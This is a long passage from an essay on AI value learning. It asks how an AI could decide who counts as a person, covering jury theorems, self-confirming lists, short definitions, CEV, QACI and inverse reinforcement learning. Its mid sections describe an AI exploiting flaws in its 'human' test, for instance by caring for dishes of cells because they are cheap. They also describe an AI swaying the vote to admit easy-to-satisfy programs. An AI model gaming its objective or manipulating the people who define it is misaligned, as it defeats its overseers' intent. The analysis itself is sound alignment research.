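$$\sum_{k=51}^{101}\binom{101}{k}\,0.6^{k}\,0.4^{\,101-k}\approx 0.98.$$

This is an instance of a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that if judges err independently and all have the same probability of being right, above one half, a larger group is more reliable, and its reliability approaches certainty as it grows. In this favourable case, admitting more people also improves the AI's later decisions.

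A short starter list needs judges who are more than slightly better than chance. According to figures in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Jury Theorems*, a group passes 80% accuracy with 17 judges if each is right 60% of the time, but needs 1,771 if each is right only 51% of the time.

The answers are also data, and the AI needs many of them. The robot with a million ready-made concepts needed about 1,850 correct labels. If each answer were right only 60% of the time, getting 101 answers per label would take about 187,000 answers, and around 2% of the resulting labels would still be wrong. Most people recognise other people far more accurately than that, so a few answers per example would be enough for ordinary cases.

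Even a 2% error rate can cause trouble if most candidates are not people. Suppose the 101 judges consider 100 unlisted people and 20,000 dolls, statues and coat stands. They will admit about 98 of the people and roughly 400 of the objects. The next list will have nearly 600 members, of whom only about 200 can answer a question. If silence counts as a "no", nobody can get more than half the votes, and the list will be empty after the next update. The AI could count only the members who answer, but that would include talking dolls and exclude sleeping babies.

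The calculation also assumes that each candidate has a correct classification independent of the vote. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this reliance on facts about correctness as the central philosophical commitment of jury theorems. The assumption is safe for the visitor in the hall, but people dispute whether an embryo or an emulated brain has a correct classification. If the vote itself makes someone a person, it makes no sense to say that the voters are right 60% of the time.

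### Shared prejudice

Members who judge separately can still make the same mistake, as the family did with the coat stand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes such errors to shared causes, including the same evidence, language and concepts, which secret voting does not remove.

A judge's average accuracy can hide such a prejudice. Suppose 80% of candidates are familiar, and each judge classifies them correctly 70% of the time. The other 20% belong to a despised group, and each judge is right about them only 20% of the time. The average is still 60%, since 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.6. But with 101 judges, the majority is almost always right about the familiar candidates and almost always wrong about the others. Its overall accuracy is about 80% instead of 98%, and adding judges with the same prejudice will not improve it.

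In this example, persons detect persons better than chance on average, as Linsefors assumes, but not when judging the very people who most need to be added to the list. Her AI would need to learn how accurate its judges are about each kind of candidate, and it would have to learn this from a source other than those judges.

### Lists that confirm themselves

Linsefors describes another way the method can fail. Because people disagree about who counts as a person, the AI may settle on a small cult whose members firmly believe that only they are real people.

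Suppose ten of a town's 1,000 inhabitants belong to such a cult, and the other 990 recognise everyone. A list of all 1,000 is stable under the update rule, since even the people whom the cult rejects get 990 votes. A list of the ten cult members is also stable, because each gets ten votes and nobody else gets any. If the designers start with 11 townspeople, five of them in the cult, then everyone outside the cult gets six votes, and the next list contains the whole town. Replacing one of the six non-members on the starter list with a cult member reduces the outsiders' votes to five, and the next list then contains only the cult.

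An AI might also prefer the cult, even after a good start, if it looks for the list whose members agree with one another most, because the cult is unanimous and the town is only nearly so. A list containing only one person, who thinks nobody else is real, would do as well as the cult's because it would have no disagreement either.

Other sets of opinions never produce a settled answer. *Procedural Group Identification* (Dimitrov, Sung and Xu, 2003), an economics paper on how a society's members can decide who belongs to a group, gives an example with three people, here named Ann, Ben and Cal. Ann recognises herself and Ben, Ben recognises himself and Cal, and Cal recognises only Ben. Under the majority rule, a list of all three shrinks to Ben, the only one with more than one vote. Ben then admits Cal. Cal now has one vote out of two, which is not more than half, so he drops out, and the list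 alternates between "Ben" and "Ben and Cal" forever.

Dimitrov and colleagues study rules that avoid this because they never remove anyone. A newcomer joins if at least one member recognises them. If the list starts with everyone who recognises themselves (Ann and Ben), it ends with all three. If it starts with everyone whom the whole society recognises (only Ben), it ends with Ben and Cal. These rules always stop, but the result depends on the starting list. They also can't correct a mistaken admission, so if one careless member recognised the doll, it would stay on the list.

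### Programs with a vote

Someone could also cheat. Linsefors imagines a person who writes many simple programs that all agree with him and then convinces the AI that they are persons.

Suppose 1,000 people are on the list, and 400 of them support a candidate whom the other 600 reject. If the cheat gets 201 programs admitted, the candidate wins by 601 votes to 600. With 1,001 programs, the cheat needs no human votes and can have every person removed from the list. The programs have to pass as persons only once, after which they can vote for one another and for any number of copies. The AI could guard against small cults by preferring the largest stable list, but that would make this problem worse, since a million programs that recognise one another would outnumber the town.

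*Manipulative Attacks and Group Identification* (Junker, 2022) surveys how an outsider can change who counts as a member by adding, removing or separating individuals, or by bribing them to change their opinions. Under some voting rules, finding an effective attack is NP-hard, meaning no known method is fast in every case. Junker notes that this gives a rule at least some protection. The protection is probably weak against programs, because someone who writes programs also decides how they vote, while an attacker who adds individuals in the surveyed attacks has to choose them from an existing pool.

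Letting each candidate decide for themselves would be a poor rule for the household robot, since a doll can play a recording of "I am a person" and a baby can't say anything. In *On the Question "Who Is a J?"*, Kasher and Rubinstein prove that self-declaration is the only rule that satisfies five conditions, one of which is that the rule must follow a unanimous opinion. But they stress that the result is a purely logical exercise and does not show that a real group should decide this way. They also start with a known society whose members all have opinions, while the robot still has to find out who the members are.

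The AI itself may have reasons to influence the vote. A commenter under Linsefors's post points out that her AI could also gain by making people easier to satisfy. It could also persuade the current members to admit many programs that are easy to satisfy. Hibbard's fixed starting time removes this incentive from each round of planning, because the agent gets no credit for satisfying newcomers. The fixed time doesn't stop outsiders from influencing the next update.

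### The order of cases

Honest judges can still reach different results depending on which cases they meet first. In *What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?*, Armstrong imagines someone who has seen only small black dogs, then meets wolves and Saint Bernards and might reasonably decide that all of them are dogs. After getting used to this wider category, they meet every other kind of dog and animal and end up with a concept of "dog-wolves". Without the Saint Bernards at the intermediate stage, they might have ended up with "small dogs". Someone who went straight from small black dogs to the full range of animals would probably have formed our usual concept of a dog.

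A commenter under the post found the general claim plausible but doubted that it works for dogs, and couldn't think of a more intuitive case. The effect seems unlikely to matter much for ordinary people, since annotators already share a settled concept. Boundary cases, for which nobody has a settled concept, are more vulnerable.

Suppose a list has 100 members who all recognise one another. Sixty of them would accept people whose brains are partly artificial, but only 45 would accept the grandfather's emulation. If the emulation comes up first, it gets 45 votes and fails. If 30 people with partly artificial brains come up first, they join the list. If all 30 then vote for the emulation, it gets 75 votes out of 130 and succeeds.

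If the AI asks about the emulation again after the 30 have joined, the result is the same in either order. But in Armstrong's example the order changes the judges' own concept, so asking them again doesn't help if they now sincerely think that wolves are dogs.

A consensus rule can have the same problem. Kasher and Rubinstein describe a staged procedure close to Hibbard's, in which people who consider themselves members join once all current members agree. They observe that whether someone is admitted can change even though nobody's opinion of that person has. For example, the mother might accept both the emulation and a neighbour, while the neighbour rejects the emulation. If the AI asks her about both at once, both join, but if the neighbour joins first, he can block the emulation.

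### Beings that are not on the list

An AI may still look after beings that are not on the list. Linsefors points out that caring about a being's wellbeing is different from considering it a person. If enough persons care about it, the AI will learn that preference and act on it. The household robot can feed the dog because the family wants it fed, without having to determine whether dogs are persons.

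This is a good answer for an animal that people love, but it protects a being only as far as listed people care about it. A stray that nobody likes gets no protection. A slave whose owner values his health might get medical treatment but not freedom, because his own wish to be free is not counted.

Linsefors admits that we were "embarrassingly slow" to conclude that all humans are persons. She thinks we do seem to get there eventually, and knows of no other method of inclusion that is flexible enough. Her optimism may not carry over to a world with a powerful AI. Excluded people have often won recognition by speaking, organising and resisting, and an AI that serves only the people already on the list could help them prevent others from winning it. Hibbard remarks that slavery persisted in the United States for most of a century after its constitution established a democracy, and concedes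 that trusting the collective judgment of all humans is risky.

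## Short definitions of "human": the case for and against

A designer could give the AI a short definition of "human", such as a DNA test or a list of names, instead of letting people vote on who counts as human. A majority could then no longer vote to exclude anyone, and the household robot would not have to ask the family whether each doll or coat stand is human.

The table applies five such definitions literally to six cases. "Living member of the species" means a whole living organism of the species *Homo sapiens*. "Reason and self-awareness" means having these capacities now. The list contains the people the designers named when they switched the robot on.

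| | Human DNA | Human body shape | Living member of the species | Reason and self-awareness | List of named people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newborn | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Only once somebody adds the name |
| Corpse | Yes, until the DNA decays | Yes | No | No | Yes, until somebody removes the name |
| Human cell culture | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Lifelike mannequin | No | Yes | No | No | No |
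| Person in a permanent coma | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Emulated brain | No | No | No | Yes, if the emulation works | Depends on what the name covers |

Most people would count the newborn and the coma patient as human, exclude the cell culture and the mannequin, and regard the corpse as the body of someone who has died. People disagree about the emulation. Only the species column fits all the settled cases.

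This definition is also the hardest of the five to write down. A woman and a dish of her cells have the same DNA, so a machine needs a criterion for what makes an organism whole to tell them apart. To tell her from her corpse, it also needs a criterion for when life ends, which doctors have revised within living memory. DNA can't be used to count people either, because identical twins share nearly all of theirs and everyone leaves DNA on things they touch.

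### What a short definition offers

A DNA test that compares 100 stretches of the genome, each 50 letters long, takes 10,000 bits if each of the four possible letters is stored in two bits. That is about as much as 200 words of English. Nobody has to label a photograph, but the robot needs a swab and a visitor who agrees to be tested. If it has only a camera, it must first learn what things with human DNA look like, which again requires examples.

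A designer can also inspect a definition before using it. Anyone can fill in the table above without building a robot. A trained recogniser has to be tested on a wax figure before anyone knows how it will classify one, and the classification may change with the lighting.

A definition also does not depend on what annotators believe, which matters most where they share a prejudice. Sapontzis (1981) observes in *A Critique of Personhood* that slave owners in the American South did not count slaves as persons, yet seem to have been well aware that slaves were rational human beings. They guarded against slaves in a way that nobody guards against cattle. Their labels would have taught a robot to exclude slaves, whereas a test for species membership would have included them. However, this protection depends on the designer, and a designer from the same society might well have written "free-born"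 into the definition.

Another argument is that a value learner may need only a clear sample of people, not the exact boundary of the category. In a city of a million people, half of whom want a new park, a test that recognises only one inhabitant in a thousand, at random, would still give the AI 1,000 people to learn from. Its estimate of support for the park would usually be within about three percentage points of the truth. A looser test that also admitted 250 talking dolls, all of which say yes, would raise the estimate to 60%. Adding more people and dolls in the same proportion would not correct this error.

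When the aim is to learn what people want, a definition that misses most people can therefore be better than one that includes a few dolls. The first hand detector that Ullman and colleagues trained missed most hands but seldom mistook anything else for a hand, and that was enough to learn from.

The argument depends on the words "at random". A test for reason and self-awareness leaves out all newborns and coma patients, whose needs differ from those of healthy adults. The robot could learn little about parks from a newborn's behaviour anyway, but it should still keep the newborn warm. The set *H* therefore specifies both whose behaviour counts as evidence and whose welfare counts, and a short, strict test may be good enough for the first purpose but quite wrong for the second.

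### Using a rough description to find people

A rough description of "human" might also be enough if it leads the AI to people who can supply the detail. This suggestion appears in a discussion of a different shortcut, in which designers specify a human mind and let it work out the values. *Human Minds are Fragile* argues that this is probably no easier than specifying the values directly. LSD or damage to part of the prefrontal cortex can transform someone's moral judgments, so a small error in describing a brain might do the same.

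One reply is evidently by Paul Christiano, since its author apologises for never naming the proposal under discussion, which was Christiano's. He thinks designers should not specify values through a definition of a mind or through language. They should use these weak descriptions only for an indirect instruction, "do whatever it is that people want", and for advice such as "when the time comes, ask people". He considers these targets much less fragile.

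In the living room, "the large warm things that talk and walk about" would lead the robot to the mother, who could tell it that the sleeping baby is human and the doll is not. The description can be wrong about many objects as long as the robot finds someone who can correct it and accepts the correction. This seems a sound way to begin recognising ordinary people. It does not settle boundary cases such as the emulation, where the mother's answer is one opinion among many. It also assumes that the robot already wants to follow her answers.

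### Definitions and distinctions

Much of the case against short definitions comes from Armstrong's difference between a definition and a distinction. Let Ω be the set of all possible objects, *E* the objects that somebody expects to meet, and *T* the members of a category among them. A distinction is any test *d* that satisfies

$$d(x)=1\ \text{for } x\in T,\qquad d(x)=0\ \text{for } x\in E\setminus T.$$

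These conditions don't restrict how *d* classifies objects outside *E*. Plato's "featherless biped" satisfied them in Athens, but it also fit the plucked chicken that Diogenes produced, which was not in *E*.

*What is a definition, how can it be extrapolated?* gives a modern counterpart, in which someone defines maleness as having a Y chromosome. This works fairly well for distinguishing among people, but as a definition it would mean that nobody before the twentieth century had any idea what maleness was, and that "male" birds are really female, since their sex chromosomes work the other way round. Defining "human" by human DNA has a similar problem, since Plato could pick out people without having heard of DNA.

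A concept and a distinction can agree on everything someone has seen but classify new objects differently. If all the dogs you had ever met were small and black, and nothing else you had seen was both, "small and black" would separate dogs from everything else. On a beach with small black rocks and a white poodle, you would still recognize the poodle as a dog, but the distinction would classify the rocks as dogs and exclude the poodle.

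An AI that acts on a distinction makes such objects more common. Armstrong compares this to an inspector judging a factory by the weight of the nails it produces. Weight is a good sign of productivity until the managers know about the measure. They can then make each nail heavier, which doesn't benefit anyone who buys nails. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop being a good one when people make it their target.

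How often a robot exploits errors in its test for "human" depends partly on how it searches for a plan. Suppose it can choose among a million plans, and the test misjudges the outcomes of 100 of them. If the robot picks at random, it will choose a misjudged plan once in 10,000 times on average. If it always picks the highest-scoring plan, and the misjudged outcomes get the highest scores, it will choose one every time, even though the test is equally accurate in both cases.

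A dish of human cells passes the DNA test, so a robot using that test can easily find something cheaper to look after than a person. Suppose the family gives the robot 4,000 euros a month and tells it to keep as many humans as possible in good health. If a person costs 1,000 euros a month and a dish of healthy cells costs five, the robot can look after four people or 800 dishes.

A designer could respond by combining several tests. Requiring both human DNA and a human shape excludes the dish and the mannequin, but still admits the corpse. Adding a test for brain activity would exclude the corpse, and perhaps some coma patients. Each new test is added to exclude objects that somebody has already thought of, as "with broad flat nails" was added to exclude the chicken. Still, it is harder for the wrong object to pass several tests than one, and that may be enough for some purposes.

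It is probably better not to let the AI maximise anything it measures with the test. If the robot uses the definition only to decide whose instructions to follow, it gains nothing from 800 dishes. It might still gain from something that passes the test and gives easy instructions, but fixing the list at the start, as Hibbard suggests, removes this incentive too. A robot that only has to greet visitors just needs to distinguish humans from the other things it meets, unless someone deliberately presents it with counterexamples, as Diogenes did.

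### When the world-model changes

A definition can also fail without any search for errors, because the AI comes to describe the world differently. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) gives the example of mass. An AI that learns what "mass" means in everyday physics, and then discovers that the world follows special relativity, has to extend the concept to the new theory in a sensible way.

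In relativity, "mass" can mean an object's mass at rest, or a larger quantity that grows with its speed. At 30 kilometres a second, about the speed of the Earth around the Sun, the two differ by roughly five parts in a billion. People who learned the word by weighing everyday objects never met a case that would show which of the two it meant.

A list of names has the same weakness. Every person that anyone has ever named had one body and one mind, in the same place, from birth to death, so the grandfather's name never had to mean one rather than the other. If the family emulates his brain after his death, the emulation has his mind but not his body, and the list doesn't determine whether he is still on it. If there are two copies of the emulation, the list also doesn't determine how many of him there are.

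### The words inside the definition

Capacity definitions work better for emulations because they do not mention bodies. But they have to use words such as "reason", "self-aware" and "agent", so they are short only for a reader who already understands those words.

"Agent" is hard to define, though it seems the simplest of them. Roughly, an agent acts for the sake of something, which a falling stone does not. But this also covers a thermostat, which acts to keep a room warm, and a bacterium, which swims towards food. Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, call defining agency an extremely important challenge. They see an unbridgeable gap between the mechanical events that physics describes and the acts of agents, and had not yet found a strict formalism for their own earlier model of agency. DeepMind's *Discovering Agents* argues for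 a formal theory of agents so that designers can recognise risky incentives in a system before they train it. A definition of "human" that relies on the word "agent" has to wait for such a theory or accept whatever the AI understands by the word.

This is a problem for advocates of short definitions. If designers define every term in measurable quantities, such as DNA sequences, the resulting distinction fails outside the situations they had in mind. If they rely on the AI's own concepts, the definition can work very well, but only as a label for something the AI learned from an enormous amount of video and text. A label may be all a designer needs, just as it was enough for the Roman who already knew what horses were, but it isn't evidence that an AI can do without the data.

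### Species or capacities

The definitions in the table classify the newborn differently partly because philosophers have used "human" and "person" to mean different things. John Locke separated the two in the seventeenth century. He thought people would call a creature of their own shape a man even if it had no more reason than a parrot, and would still call a parrot a parrot if it philosophised. He defined a "person" as a thinking being that can regard itself as the same being at different times and places.

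Mary Anne Warren used a capacity account in a 1973 article on abortion. She listed consciousness, reasoning, self-motivated activity, communication and self-awareness, and argued that a being with none of these is not a person, even if it is genetically human. Peter Singer also reserves "person" for rational and self-aware beings. He adds that belonging to a particular species does not in itself give a being's interests more weight.

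Both accounts imply that a newborn is not yet a person. Warren replied that killing infants would still normally be wrong, partly because other people care about them, and Singer gives weight to the suffering of any being, whether or not it is a person. Many critics find these replies inadequate. They hold that a newborn matters as a member of a kind whose adults normally reason, even if it can't reason yet. This view relies on species membership, which again raises Singer's question of why species should matter.

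Sapontzis thinks the dispute treats two concepts as one. In its descriptive use, "person" refers to a kind of thing that has a body, moves, feels, acts on its own initiative and forms ideas about the world. He argues that in practice people apply the word to all human beings and only to them, and that they go by the body at least as much as by the mind. A normal adult dog behaves more intelligently than an infant, yet we call the infant a person and not the dog. Discussions of abortion likewise often depend on when the foetus comes to look human.

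In its moral use, "person" is a status that carries rights to life, dignity and a fulfilling life. People may use anything without that status as a means to their own ends, and any kindness they show it is optional.

Sapontzis argues that neither logic nor language connects being human with being a person in the moral sense, someone whose life we must respect. "She is a human being" states a fact, while "we must respect her life" is an evaluation. Someone who accepted the first and denied the second would be callous, but not confused like someone who spoke of a married bachelor. The two concepts have not always gone together in history either. Some tribes have counted only their own members as persons, and Hindus and followers of other vegetarian traditions have counted some animals.

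If he is right, a designer has two separate problems. The first is finding the human beings in a room, a descriptive task that labels, video and perhaps a short definition can help with. The second is deciding what status to give them in the robot's goals, a moral choice that no amount of data about what humans look like can settle. Similarly, a DNA test can establish that the dish contains human cells, but not whether the robot should feed them.

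Sapontzis dismisses objections from science fiction. He argues that we formed our concepts for ordinary experience and that extraordinary cases "call for decisions and not for discoveries", a phrase he borrows from an article on robots by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. The remark is more useful now than it was in 1981, because an AI may one day encounter an emulated brain.

A short definition decides whether borderline cases such as an embryo or an emulation count as human. "Living member of the species" excludes the emulation and probably includes the embryo, while "reason and self-awareness" reverses both verdicts. We learn nothing new about embryos or emulations from either result. With labelled data, the robot would reproduce the annotators' verdicts, for instance that 40 of 100 call the embryo a person. Somebody would still have to decide whom to ask and what to do about the other 60.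 With a definition, everyone can see the decision and argue with it before the robot acts on it, but a mistake stays in place unless the designers have provided a way to change it.

*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* proposes giving moral weight only to beings that evolved. This single criterion would include the emulated grandfather, since evolution shaped his mind, and exclude an AI that engineers built to serve people, however intelligent it was. The post argues that evolved beings have their own interests, which others can only accommodate, whereas people can build a machine that wants nothing for itself. It regards rights for AIs as a danger to human survival.

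The criterion gives a definite answer on the emulation, though it needs an addition to separate people from dogs. But its answer depends on a being's history. If somebody bred silicon creatures in the physical world until they had drives of their own, the post's criterion would include them but presumably exclude an identical creature made in a factory. Anyone who thinks present experience is what matters will reject this. The post presents its advice as practical and makes no claim about what is morally right in itself.

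### Whose volition an AI would extrapolate

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), a proposal for what a very advanced AI should eventually do, relies on a two-word definition, "existing humans". Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* describes an AI that would work out what these people would want if they knew everything it knew, could consider all the arguments as quickly as it could, and understood themselves perfectly. It would then act where most of them would agree. For example, they might all want to avoid extinction but disagree about pizza toppings.

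Some people have asked why the AI should not extrapolate the volitions of all mammals too. Yudkowsky answers that including them could be a mistake, and that the designers' choice would make it permanent. If people would conclude on reflection that animals deserve a say, people's extrapolated volitions will give animals one. An animal's extrapolated wishes might also be very strange, perhaps including a wish to rule over other suffering animals. It also seems fair to him that people who want to protect animals should use some of their own influence to do so, since others may not share their view.

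He leaves out intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe for similar reasons, as some might have values as alien as a parasitic wasp's. He has more sympathy for the dead, whose values are less likely to be alien and some of whom contributed to building AI. But "the people who are still alive" is a simple boundary that includes everyone in the present political process. The dead physicist Leo Szilard, for example, cannot object to being left out, and the living can still decide to include him.

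Yudkowsky includes infants and uncontacted tribes, although they can't complain either. They will live in the future that the AI shapes, their relatives might take offence if it ignored them, and leaving out powerless living people seems much worse to him than leaving out the dead. He also includes any cryonics patients (people frozen after legal death in the hope of later revival) who can be retrieved. This makes the boundary less simple than it looks, because someone must first determine which patients are retrievable.

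Arbital acknowledges that the first two arguments against including mammals would equally justify extrapolating only the people who build the AI. Including everyone else could also be a mistake, and if leaving them out were the mistake, the builders' extrapolated volitions could correct it. The case for including all humans but no other mammals therefore depends on the argument about fairness and possible protest. Infants complicate that argument. If it is wrong to ignore a powerless baby because of what the AI's actions will do to it, an advocate for animals can give the same reason for including a calf.

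A commenter on the page denies that "existing humans" is a natural choice. Some people might want to give equal weight to everyone alive, or to every creature whose wishes an AI could extrapolate. Others might want to weight people by their present influence, or to include past or future generations. The commenter does not think any of these is a strong focal point, meaning an option people would settle on without negotiating. If the purpose is to prevent a fight over AI, it would seem more natural to give everyone enough influence that they have no reason to start one. Equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of many researchers, investors and regulators, whose cooperation the project needs.

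Arbital also has an extreme example of the worry that human volitions may not protect other beings: suppose 90% of humanity, even after full reflection, would gladly create artificial people and hurt them. Yudkowsky suggests that the extrapolated volition of those who contributed to the project could accept or reject the result for everyone. If they reject it, the AI would repeat the process without the parts of people's volitions that would disregard others if they had unchecked power. If the contributors reject the new result too, the AI shuts down. This protects the artificial people, provided that the contributors care about them. But it gives a small list of people a veto over the large one, which brings back part of the problem that "existing humans" was supposed to avoid.

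Including everyone can be dangerous for humans too. Yudkowsky added a note in 2023 on an objection by Thomas Cederborg to one way of combining people's wishes, a negotiation that starts from the prospect of a randomly chosen dictator. If 1% of people truly want a hell for everybody else, and this hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good, the others can expect

$$0.99\times 1 - 0.01\times 100 = -0.01$$

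from the lottery, which is worse than nothing. They would therefore concede almost the whole future to the 1% to avoid it. Yudkowsky agrees that this rules out such a starting point. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, question whether designers should align AIs with human preferences at all, given that there are sociopaths and sadists among us. A perfect definition of "human" would include them.

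### Formal attempts to single out a person

Some researchers have tried to avoid the word "human" by describing one particular person in mathematical terms. *A formalization of indirect normativity* (Christiano, 2012) defines the AI's goal as whatever that person would eventually choose under favourable conditions. Christiano did not consider this an adequate solution, but as far as he knew, it was the first precise specification of a goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restriction.

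The first step is to record what reaches the person and what the person does. Write *xₜ* for the input at moment *t* and *yₜ* for the response. The model of the person is then the shortest program that reproduces the record:

$$\hat q=\arg\min_q |q|\quad\text{such that}\quad q(x_1,\dots,x_t)=y_t\ \text{ for every recorded } t.$$

Next, the specification places this model in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources and, in effect, centuries to think. The AI's utility function is the one the model finally produces. Nobody has to run the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* (2023) compares its result to the number of primes below an astronomically large number, which is easy to define although nobody can calculate it exactly. The hope is that the AI can reason about the result, at least approximately. But an AI might become powerful before it could reason well about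 anything so abstract.

The proposal requires a detailed record of one individual, but no label, because the record itself determines who the person is. The sample-size bound gives a rough idea of how long the record might have to be. If a billion bits (an invented figure) were enough to single out the right program, and the record contained one yes/no response per second, the bound with ε = δ = 0.01 would be about 69 billion seconds, or 2,200 years.

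In his reply to *Human Minds are Fragile*, Christiano argues that if small changes to a mind produce large changes in behaviour, it becomes easier to specify a person precisely, because wrong models quickly make wrong predictions. In the example, if every wrong program failed in at least half of all cases, the bound would fall to about 1.4 billion seconds, or 44 years. Brain scans provide far more than one bit a second and could reduce the time required much further. However, the calculation treats moments as independent samples, even though consecutive moments in one person's life are related.

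A larger difficulty is that the bound covers only situations like those in the record, and nobody has ever spent centuries in a simulated environment thinking about what is good. Two models could make the same predictions about every breakfast and conversation in the record and still produce different conclusions after 300 years of such thinking. The utility function depends on those conclusions.

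*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* adds that modelling a brain involves moral choices that look like technical ones. For example, designers have a reason to leave hunger out of the model because it makes people less charitable, but the capacity to suffer, including from hunger, seems to be part of what makes people compassionate. The designers also have to choose whose brain to use and how long to run the model. The post concludes that this approach replaces the question of right and wrong with the question of how long to run a simulation, about which nobody has strong intuitions.

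Christiano had already warned about specifications of this kind in *Hazards for formal specifications* (2011). If the universe follows deterministic laws with a short description, the best explanation of someone's behaviour may consist of those laws, and the designers will have learned nothing specific to the person. An agent with far greater resources may also be simulating the person, and could control the results of the experiment by interfering with the surroundings without the person noticing. The annotator-belief hypothesis raises a similar problem, because the best explanation of the data is again about something other than what the designers meant.

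Tamsin Leake's question-answer counterfactual interval (QACI) proposal uses computer files to locate a person. Orthogonal, the research organisation where she developed it, describes QACI as its best candidate for a formal goal. Someone receives a file containing a question, works on the question for a fixed time and saves a file containing the answer. The goal refers to what the answer file would have contained if the question file had been different. The person answering supplies the judgment, so the mathematics doesn't have to describe a human being.

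It does have to find the files in a mathematical description of the whole world. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* introduces a "carver" function that splits a world into the piece of data and everything else, and provides a way to put different data back in the same place. In most other worlds, the same extraction method would return garbage. The hope is that it works often enough for the correct cases to outweigh the noise.

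QACI therefore needs almost no data about people, only the exact contents of the two files. A flexible enough rule for extracting data could "find" the file in almost anything. This is a bigger worry than a chance copy, since a file of 1,000 random bits has only about a 1 in 10^301 chance of appearing at any given place by accident. Orthogonal's *the qaci alignment plan table of contents* lists locating the data as a separate research topic. In *formalizing the qaci alignment formal goal*, Leake and Persson present a full mathematical version, which they believe has most of the critical details filled in.

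Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, proposes that the AI look for the agents in its own past. An agent counts as a "precursor" if it could have prevented the AI from ever running. The engineers who built the household robot would qualify. The robot could gain nothing by creating people who are easy to satisfy, because anyone whose existence depends on what the robot does would not be a precursor. If it altered existing people, only their earlier selves would count.

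Kosoy suggests identifying the user by looking for the precursor with the closest causal connection to the AI. What the user sees depends very strongly on what the AI displays, and the AI's input depends on the user's actions. The AI would then infer a utility function from each relevant precursor and follow a combination of those functions.

An AI can find precursors without labelled examples, but it needs a theory for identifying an agent and its goals in a description of the physical world. It must also work out which precursors are human, since they may include animals and earlier AIs. Kosoy hopes to do this with measures of intelligence, information about other AIs and a very rough model of humans from neuroscience. She has no concrete plan for a good enough classifier, and expects building one to require knowledge from outside computer science.

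## From identifying people to learning what they value

Suppose one of these methods works, and the household robot's set *H* contains everyone in the family and nothing else. The robot still has to infer what these people want from what they do. It can go wrong before it considers any goals, because it may not know which of the events around the mother are her actions.

### Where a person ends

When the mother types a message, her phone changes two of the words. The phone also reorders washing powder every month, and her car brakes by itself when the car in front slows down. A robot that learns about her only by predicting what happens around her has little reason to separate what she does from what the machines do. Its model of "the mother" could include her phone and car, as if she herself had wifi and could travel at 150 kilometres an hour. Its predictions would still be good, because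 she and her phone are seldom apart.

This is a mistake about an ordinary person, but recognition tests would miss it. The robot could trace the outline of her body in every photograph and still attribute the phone's behaviour to her. The mistake starts to cause trouble when the robot acts on it. If the robot thinks she chose to place each monthly order, it will infer that she always wants more washing powder and keep buying it even when the cupboard is full.

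The philosopher Richard Rorty, summarising Donald Davidson, wrote that someone who thinks beavers are pure white, live in deserts and weigh 300 pounds has no beliefs about beavers, true or false. Similarly, a robot with enough such errors about people would have no beliefs about people. If its designers used its internal label "mother" to tell it whose wishes to serve, they would be referring to something other than the mother.

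Varied data should help a robot distinguish a person from the objects she carries. A robot that adapts to only one household sees the mother and her phone together every day. A robot that has also learned from recordings of swimmers, of people in the 1950s and of one phone in many hands would predict badly if it treated person and phone as one thing. If capable learners do converge on similar concepts, they will probably find this boundary too. Aids that a person uses to carry out her own intentions are harder to classify. A shopping list in the mother's handwriting is better evidence of what she wants than most of her movements, although it is only paper. To use that evidence, the robot has to know which objects she uses to carry out her choices and which run on settings she has forgotten.

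### Tea, coffee and inverse reinforcement learning

Once the robot has identified which actions are hers, it can try inverse reinforcement learning. It starts with a description of the situations she can be in, the actions open to her and their likely results. It then searches for a reward function, a score for every action in every situation, that would explain her behaviour. Early methods chose the reward function under which the observed behaviour scored higher than the alternatives by the widest margin.

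*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) explains why designers often prefer learning what people value to imitating what they do. A robot that copied the mother's movements would fail in a new kitchen. If it knew she was making tea, it could find another way to make it, perhaps a better one.

People also make mistakes, so most later methods assume that they are noisily rational, meaning that they usually choose the better option and choose it more often the better it is. Suppose the mother takes tea over coffee 9 times in 10. Let Δ be how much more she values tea, and β how reliably she acts on what she values. Then

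$$P(\text{tea})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta\Delta}}=0.9,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \beta\Delta=\ln 9\approx 2.2.$$

The data determine the product, and many pairs of numbers have that product.

| Reliability β | Extra value of tea Δ | What she would be like |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | She mildly prefers tea and acts on it reliably |
| 0.5 | 4.4 | She strongly prefers tea but acts erratically |
| −1 | −2.2 | She prefers coffee and tends to act against her own preference |

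After 100 independent choices, the robot can estimate that βΔ lies roughly between 1.5 and 2.9. After 10,000, it can narrow the range to between 2.13 and 2.26, but the choices still give it no information about which row of the table is right.

The difference between the first two rows matters when the robot has to compare the strength of preferences. If the father also takes tea 9 times in 10 and there is one tea bag left, the robot can't tell from these choices who would miss it more. It could compare the mother's preferences with each other if it assumed that β is the same for all her decisions. If she takes a bath instead of a shower three times in four, βΔ is ln 3, or about 1.1, so her preference for baths would be half as strong as her preference for tea. But β may differ between the two decisions if, for example, she chooses her breakfast half asleep and her bath with care.

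Sotala describes a psychological test, "Less Is More", that produces something like a negative β. A child points at a tray with five treats or one with two, and receives the treats on the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five, even though they understand the rule. A robot that assumed a positive β would conclude that they prefer fewer treats. Random noise doesn't explain this behaviour, because the children keep making the same mistake.

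### Why simplicity does not settle it

The tea example has one choice and two unknowns. Mindermann and Armstrong prove that the ambiguity remains even if the robot knows what a person would do in every possible situation. They split a person into a reward function *R* and a planner *p*, which turns the reward function into behaviour π and contains all the person's skill, biases and mistakes. A pair is compatible with the behaviour if

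$$p(R)=\pi.$$

For any behaviour π and any reward function, there is a compatible planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function and always produce π.

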